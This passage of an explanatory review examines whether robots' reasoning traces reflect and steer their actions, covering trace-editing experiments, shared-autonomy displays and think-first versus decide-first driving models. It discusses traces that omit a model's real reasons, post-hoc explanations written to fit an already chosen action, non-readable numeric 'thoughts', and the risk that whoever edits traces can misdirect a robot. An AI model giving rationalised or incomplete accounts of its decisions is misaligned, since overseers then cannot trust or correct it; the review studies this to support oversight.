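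### When the plan is right and the action is wrong

A robot can also write a good plan and then fail to carry it out. In October 2025, Wu and colleagues described a simulated arm that wrote a plan to pick up a tin of soup but then grabbed the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, one version of their model always wrote correct plans, and most failures came from the movements.

They also call this a lack of faithfulness, but they mean something different. Foutter and colleagues ask whether the trace reflects how the robot chose its action, while Wu and colleagues ask whether the action achieves what the plan describes. If a robot arm slips while following its plan, it has acted on its stated reasons but still leaves the person with the wrong food.

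Their remedy is a check while the robot is running:

1. The model writes the next step of its plan, for example, to pick up the soup.
2. It generates up to ten possible sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence will end.
4. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the predicted final picture with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this check, the arm succeeded in 94 to 97 per cent of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, the check improved success by up to 15 per cent over earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, the arm succeeded only 45 per cent of the time, although this was still the highest rate among the methods they compared.

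The check makes the written plan a better forecast for someone watching the arm. It also gives the plan some influence it might not have had before, because GPT-4o would reject the soup if the plan mentioned butter. However, the check doesn't test whether the plan is sensible, so if the robot plans to fetch the wrong medicine, the check makes it more likely to do so.

The results may also overstate how well the method works, because it predicted outcomes using a copy of the simulator the arm was working in. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would sometimes be wrong, and GPT-4o can misjudge a grasp that the camera does not show clearly. The check also cannot select a good sequence if all ten are bad.

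Zhang and colleagues move this kind of checking into training, so the robot needs to generate only one sequence when it is working. They reward movements that match the motion described in the trace and are predicted to bring the gripper to the position the trace specifies. This makes the text and movement match more closely, but the text could still omit why the robot chose that motion.

### Replacing a wrong trace with a correct one

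The most direct evidence comes from changing the robot's reasoning trace and observing what it does. Trinh, Azam and colleagues did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) with DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a new trace before each short burst of movement. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks, such as turning on a stove. All ten take place in the same scene, so the picture does not show which task the robot is supposed to do.

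The researchers altered the instruction, the trace or both so that the text no longer described the original task. They always measured success on that original task, over 600 attempts for each combination.

| Instruction | Trace | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered to be wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
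| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

The robot nearly always failed when given a wrong instruction. When the researchers supplied the reasoning trace the model would have written for the correct instruction, the success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, even though the instruction was still wrong. All ten tasks improved, by between 10 and 87 points. Only the trace contained the correct goal, so it must have influenced the robot's movements.

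Even with the correct trace, success remained 38.0 points below the level with a correct instruction. The researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. They caution that the gap is not an exact measure of the instruction's separate influence, because the conflict between the instruction and the trace, or the way they inserted the trace, may also have lowered success.

If the instruction affected the robot's movements only through the trace, a wrong trace should have been about as harmful as a wrong instruction, but the robot still succeeded in 76.5 per cent of attempts with a correct instruction and a wrong trace. The altered traces kept some correct details, which may have helped, but the instruction probably also influenced the movements directly, as the *o* in *p*(*a* | *z*, *o*) allows.

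How much the trace matters also depends on the task. In earlier runs, wrong traces reduced success by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets, where the robot relies less on language because the scene or the general form of the task makes it clearer what to do. A company that tested its robot only on tasks like those in the other three sets might conclude that the traces hardly matter, and then sell the robot to a hospital where it has to pick out one patient's medicine from several on the same table.

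Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhengxian Huang and colleagues, who gave robot models traces and instructions for different tasks. One model, GraspVLA, completed the trace's task in 94.2 per cent of trials and the instruction's task in none, but whether the trace or the instruction determined the robot's action varied between models. In 2024, Michał Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite another model's traces, and success on its hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. The instructions in that experiment were already correct, and the 2026 repair result suggests that a corrected trace may help less when the instruction is wrong.

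Evidence that one model follows its trace therefore doesn't guarantee that another does. The Alpamayo review is also a reason to repeat the test after retraining, since a model's driving can change while its explanations stay the same. Where traces do influence movement, anyone who can edit them may be able to misdirect the robot, so makers also need to control who has that access.

### Reasons that an influential trace leaves out

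A trace can affect a robot's action and still omit the main reason for it. Suppose a care robot writes that it will take the cup on the left because that one is clean. An engineer changes "left" to "right", and the robot takes the other cup, so the trace does affect the action. But the robot may favour whichever cup is nearest its gripper and call that one clean. That preference would shape the trace through *p*(*z* | *o*), before the engineer edits it. To detect this, the engineer would have to move the cups, or put a dirty one nearest the gripper, and see which one the robot describes as clean.

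The hazard test by Foutter and colleagues hints at omissions of this kind, even in the model they trained for consistency. The model's path responded suitably to the added hazard in about 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8 per cent), but its reasoning did so in only about 12 (18.2 per cent). So in at least nine scenes, the car planned a suitable response that its trace did not properly explain. Some of those paths may have been suitable by luck. In the other scenes, the model was probably reacting to something in the picture that a passenger would not have known about from reading the trace.

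## Does showing reasoning help or hurt the task?

Showing reasoning can affect a task through both the person and the robot. The person learns something about the robot but has to look or listen to do so. A passenger who reads a car's reasoning trace, for example, has less attention left for the road. The robot may act differently if it has to put its reasons into words first, and a car that writes the trace before it steers has less time to react.

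### Steering an arm together

Attention is scarcest when the person is also controlling the robot. In shared autonomy, software blends the person's commands with the robot's own, based on its guess of what the person wants. The arm that Belsare and colleagues tested in June 2026 moved according to the rule

*u* = (1 − *α*)*u*ₕ + *αu*ᵣ.

Here *u*ₕ is the movement the person asks for with the joystick, and *u*ᵣ is the movement that would take the arm to the object the robot predicts they want. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its prediction.

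A made-up example shows why people might need a display. A person pushes the joystick to move the arm left at 10 centimetres a second, towards a cup. The robot has inferred that they want the bottle on the right, so it commands the arm to move right at the same speed. If *α* is 0.4, the arm moves left at 2 centimetres a second. If *α* is 0.6, it moves right at 2 centimetres a second, against the person's push. Without a display, the person can't tell whether the robot has picked the wrong object or the joystick is faulty.

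The 25 participants did two tasks. In one, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom. In the other, they picked three items out of a cluttered six and sorted them into recycling bins. They did each task with the joystick alone, with the robot's help but no display, and with the robot's help plus each of four displays. Afterwards they chose the version they liked best.

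| Version | What the person saw or heard | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | Nothing | 4% | 8% |
| Help without a display | Nothing | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | A box around the object the robot had guessed | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes around all the candidates, with names, confidence scores and colours from red to green | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse spoken | The object's name whenever the guess changed | 12% | 16% |
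| Rich spoken | The name and confidence score of each candidate above 40 per cent | 0% | 8% |

In both tasks, all four displays increased the share of time that the robot's guess matched the person's goal, and reduced corrections. Belsare and colleagues counted a correction whenever the robot's guess changed. They argued that because the software was the same throughout, any extra changes came from how people moved the joystick. The four displays did not differ significantly on either measure. People seem to have benefited from knowing the robot's current goal, and there is no sign that the confidence scores helped them further.

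The displays also made the robot's guesses more accurate without any change to its software. The robot works out what people want partly from how they move the joystick, so someone who sees a box around the wrong object can steer more clearly towards the right one. The results show better coordination, which probably makes the arm more useful, but Belsare and colleagues do not report how long the tasks took or how often people completed them.

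Trust rose less reliably. The researchers compared each display with help that came without one, and corrected for the greater risk of a chance finding when making several comparisons. After this correction, only the sparse visual display in the sorting task raised trust significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. They conclude that the effect depends on the task, but the same display raised average trust by almost as much in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28, so the effect may be similar in both.

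People's preferences changed much more. Thirteen of the 25 participants liked the rich visual display best for shelving, but only four did for sorting. One participant liked seeing the confidence scores on the shelving task but "did not even look at the labels or the numbers" while sorting. Another found the rich spoken display so distracting that they could not concentrate at all. People can glance at a screen when they choose, but speech interrupts them, and this robot spoke more often when its confidence was lowest. A few participants still preferred brief speech because it let them keep their eyes on the arm.

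There was no sign of the distraction in the logs, where the rich displays reduced corrections too. It might have been visible in completion times. The participants came from a university campus and averaged 28 years old. Belsare and colleagues want to test the displays with people who have motor impairments, for whom steering may already take more effort.

### Errors that people notice sooner

A robot can show what it has understood without a screen or a voice. In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005), 21 people taught a humanoid robot called Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. Leonardo could not speak. With some participants, it looked at whatever they pointed to, followed their faces with its eyes and shrugged when it had not understood. With the others,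 it mostly looked straight ahead, and it nodded or shook its head only in answer to direct questions.

Leonardo often made mistakes because its software could miss a pointing gesture or mishear a sentence. The researchers analysed videos of nine people in each group.

| Average time to finish | With glances and shrugs | With answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 101 seconds | 175 seconds |
| At most one error | 64 seconds | 82 seconds |
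| Two to four errors | 119 seconds | 184 seconds |
| More than four errors | 118 seconds | 401 seconds |

Leonardo's glances helped people catch errors early. If someone pointed to the blue button and Leonardo kept looking at the red one, the person could see that it had missed the gesture. Some people then named the red button first. With the less expressive Leonardo, people discovered the error only when they asked it to press a button, and by then it was harder to work out what had gone wrong.

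Breazeal and colleagues give no significance test for the times, and the average of 401 seconds must come from only a few people. The group that saw Leonardo glance and shrug also had fewer errors (three on average, against six), which may be partly luck, since accents and long sleeves could confuse the software. But they also finished sooner than people in the other group who had a similar number of errors. In the questionnaire, they rated their understanding of Leonardo higher, but not the effectiveness of the interaction. A satisfaction survey might therefore not have shown the time they saved.

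In one session, a stray nod from the robot Leonardo misled a participant into thinking it had learned a button's name, and the participant took longer than usual to discover the error. People read such signals quickly and without much thought, so false ones are especially harmful.

Later work suggests that nonverbal signals are most useful when people have a lot to do. Admoni, Weng and colleagues (2016), in *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations*, found that a robot's nonverbal behaviour made little difference to an easy task. When people had more steps to memorise or had to deal with an interruption, the robot's behaviour helped them remember more and finish sooner. In the 2026 sorting task, by contrast, the harder work put people off the richest display. This may be because half a dozen labelled boxes with changing percentages are harder to follow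 than a glance while doing something else.

### Operators and workload

Someone supervising a power plant or a group of ships has more displays to read than someone steering a robot arm, so adding the automation's reasons could overload them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with control-room operators. Transparency brought the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual plant components. The third experiment did not reproduce those benefits when the automation took over the steps of a procedure. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that the principle extends to automation that acts as an agent. A care robot that plans its own errands is more like automation that carries out a procedure than automation that controls a single valve.

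In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed tests of the US Army group's three-level model. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicts, but not consistently from one level to the next. Effects on workload were mostly weak and not statistically significant, though one experiment found large effects on some aspects of workload. According to the review, the rise in trust that Mercado and colleagues reported in 2016 appeared only in particular blocks of the data.

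Skraaning and colleagues concluded that it was too early to call the model validated. They also pointed out that researchers had put different information into displays meant to represent the same level, so a disappointing result could come from a flaw in one display rather than in the model. The review gives little reason to fear that transparency always makes operators much busier, but the mixed designs make it hard to tell which displays are safe to add.

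Later evidence from shipping is more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers a ship away from collisions. Koen van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected the navigators' awareness of the situation and their performance, but not their workload.

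Extra workload is not necessarily bad. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with a more transparent display checked the automation less and decided faster. In high-risk missions, they had a higher workload and checked more, but they got better at rejecting the automation's wrong advice. Checking less is an improvement only if the display already shows people what they would have checked; otherwise, they may have become complacent.

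Designers can spare operators this work by hiding the automation, which is reasonable as long as it never fails. Skraaning and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a warning. Developers deliberately let MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down, run in the background. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A display that takes a little of the crew's attention on every flight may be worth having for the one flight when the automation fails.

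### Reasons before or after the action

Writing out its reasoning may make a robot perform better or worse, even if nobody reads it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) compares models that reason first with models that act first and explain afterwards. The researchers work at the car maker Li Auto and used its private driving data, so other groups cannot repeat the main experiments exactly.

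In one task, a car in an underground car park has to find the exit. A model that thinks first might describe an exit sign pointing right, conclude that it should turn right and then give that command. A model that decides first gives the command straight away and then writes the same text. With *o* for the observation, *z* for the trace and *a* for the action, deciding first means that

*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*a* | *o*) *p*(*z* | *a*, *o*).

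The term for the action does not contain *z*, because the trace does not exist yet and so cannot influence the action.

When the trace comes first, it can strongly influence the model's output. Lin and colleagues replaced the model's trace with a fixed one that described an exit sign on the right and concluded "turn right", whatever the camera showed. The model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100 per cent is perfect, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of the scene but reversed the directions in its decision, and the score fell to 16.80 per cent.

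The second test shows that the model's stated decision controls the command, but not that its stated reasons do. Lin and colleagues think it shows that the model follows its reasoning and does not simply copy a direction, but their own example suggests otherwise. The altered trace still mentioned a left-turn sign for the lift, yet concluded that the car should turn right. A model that copied this conclusion would turn right even though the sign was a reason to turn left.

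The trace mattered much less when the car planned a path on an open road. A wrong trace raised the average distance between the planned path and the correct one only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. How closely a model follows its trace depends on the task, as it did with the simulated arm that turned on a stove.

### Weaker and stronger models

Thinking first helped the weakest version of the driving model but not the stronger ones. Lin and colleagues tested three versions. The first was trained only to connect pictures with words, the second was also trained on driving scenes, and the third was trained on traffic signs and parking markers as well. These are their scores for commands in the car park.

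| Version of the model | No written reasoning | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and words | 63.73% | 68.89% |
| Driving scenes added | 70.40% | 69.13% |
| Signs and markers added | 73.49% | 72.14% |

The researchers suggest that a weak model needs the written steps, while a stronger one can already work from the picture, so the text is mainly another source of error. This is plausible, but it is based on three versions of one model, and the stronger versions lost only about 1.3 percentage points.

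Training on better traces removed the loss. The original traces often listed parked cars and zone labels that were irrelevant to the decision, and 85 per cent included general safety advice. When Lin and colleagues trained the strongest version on shorter traces with only the relevant observations, it scored 73.85 per cent when it reasoned first, slightly more than with no written reasoning. This suggests that some of the harm came from the poor quality of the reasoning rather than from reasoning itself.

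Deciding first gave better results than thinking first with the original traces, both for the strongest driving model and for a simulated robot arm.

| | No written reasoning | Thinking first | Deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct commands in the car park (F1) | 73.49% | 72.14% | 74.50% |
| Average path error (lower is better) | 1.82 m | 1.83 m | 1.80 m |
| Tasks completed by the robot arm | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

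The arm scored higher with written reasoning in either order, and the order changed its score by only about two points. The score without reasoning came from earlier work by other researchers, so differences in training may explain some of the gain.

Lin and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the order, because the model trained to think first and the model trained to decide first had learned different things before the test. They announce a further test in which a model trained to think first has to act first, but give no figures for it. Their results for a single model trained on an equal mix of both orders partly address this problem. It scored 74.04 per cent when it decided first and 71.71 per cent when it thought first, so the order used during the test seems to affect the score, at least for a model trained on both.

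The paper's most accurate path predictions came from reasoning first with the improved traces, with an average error of 1.74 metres against 1.80 for deciding first. Lin and colleagues do not report results for a model that learns from the improved traces but decides first. They argue that good traces are too expensive to produce on a large scale, which is a practical reason to prefer deciding first but does not show that it is always better.

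### The cost of explaining afterwards

The model that decided before writing its explanations did about one point better in the car park than the model that never wrote any, even though the explanations could not affect its commands. Lin and colleagues infer that learning to write explanations had improved how the network interprets pictures. A company could therefore train a robot to explain itself, which would improve its performance, and then switch the explanations off.

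If the company leaves the explanations on, people get explanations that played no part in the decisions. An explanation may still be true, but the model has no record like R5's and writes text to fit an action it has already chosen. If it has turned left by mistake, it may describe a sign that would justify turning left. Lin and colleagues suggest using these explanations for safety audits, but they did not test whether the explanations gave the real causes. An auditor could begin by covering the sign mentioned in an explanation and checking whether the model still gives the same command.

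Deciding first also has a safety advantage, because a false trace cannot misdirect a model that has already acted. A false trace ruined the performance of the model that thought first. The drawback of deciding first is that people can't change what the robot does by correcting its reasoning, which Zawalski and colleagues did in 2024 with a robot that thought first. They have to change the action itself.

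The shared autonomy experiment suggests a compromise. Its sparse visual display showed only the goal, without reasons, and the goal came from the same guess that moved the arm. A model that decides before it writes its reasons could similarly put a box around the cup before the robot moves and explain later. That would be enough for someone who knows which cup they want. But an operator who has to judge a plan would lose an important check if the reasons came later. In the convoy experiment, people accepted far fewer bad suggestions when they saw the reason in time to compare it with other messages.

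### Time spent writing

Reasoning aloud made Pepper very slow to act. Written reasoning is faster, but a model still produces it one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a coded movement. Lin and colleagues calculate the delay from the number of tokens. Their driving model wrote 130 tokens of reasoning on average and needed 3 for a command, so it takes 133 steps to produce a command if it reasons first and 3 if it decides first, a ratio of about 44. For the robot arm, with 172 tokens of reasoning and 7 for a movement, the ratio is about 26.

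These figures leave out the work that both orders require, and they are not measured times. Suppose a model takes 0.2 seconds to process the picture and 0.02 seconds to write each token. It would give a command after 0.26 seconds if it decided first and after 2.86 seconds if it thought first, so deciding first would be 11 times faster rather than 44. A car moving through the car park at 10 kilometres an hour would still travel about seven metres further before it had a command if the model thought first.

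The saving applies only if the robot can act, or stop writing, as soon as it has decided. Otherwise, both orders take equally long. A robot could also write a plan once and follow it for several movements, which would spread the delay across them, but the plan would be out of date if something changed.

### Reasoning that is not in words

Some developers are replacing written reasoning with reasoning in numbers. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that words are too coarse for controlling movement. An instruction such as "pick up the cup" covers many small movements and gives little information about the exact angle of the gripper. The paper cites several other robot models from 2025 and 2026 that also reason without writing everything out.

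The model first produces up to two "thoughts", each a list of numbers, and then uses them to plan its next 16 movements. During training, a second copy of the model, whose settings are a running average of the first one's, has to predict the right movements from the same thoughts. This discourages the first copy from producing thoughts that only it can use.

In simulated tests with altered objects, positions and instructions, the model's average success rate was 64.0 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for π0.5, the model it was built on. Most of the gain came when objects had moved or the task had changed, so the robot couldn't succeed by repeating what it did in training. On two real robots, the researchers report that the average success rate on parts of tasks was 40.4 and 26.3 per cent higher than with π0.5, but each task had few trials. The main comparison does not include a version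 of the model that reasons in words, so it does not show that reasoning in numbers works better.

These thoughts don't help a patient who wants to know where the robot is going. Wu, Matsushima and Ota call them shareable and verifiable, meaning that another copy of the model can use them, not that a person can read them. As with the bottle-opening robot of 2019, what helps the robot do the task may not be what helps people follow what it is doing.

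Researchers can still get some information from the numbers. Wu, Matsushima and Ota plotted the thoughts of a clothes-sorting robot and found different patterns for green socks on its left and on its right. In one trial, someone threw the socks from the left to the right while the robot was working, and the plot moved from the pattern for the left towards the one for the right. In another trial, the pattern barely changed as people threw in irrelevant objects, then shifted sharply when the green socks appeared.

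A developer might be able to train a second program to recognise such patterns and put a box around the robot's target. That could give people the same help as the sparse display on the shared arm, without making the robot stop to write. But this program would have to infer the target, whereas the box on the shared arm came directly from the guess that controlled the arm. Before anyone relied on the program, the developer would need to move the socks many times and check that the box and the gripper went to the same place.
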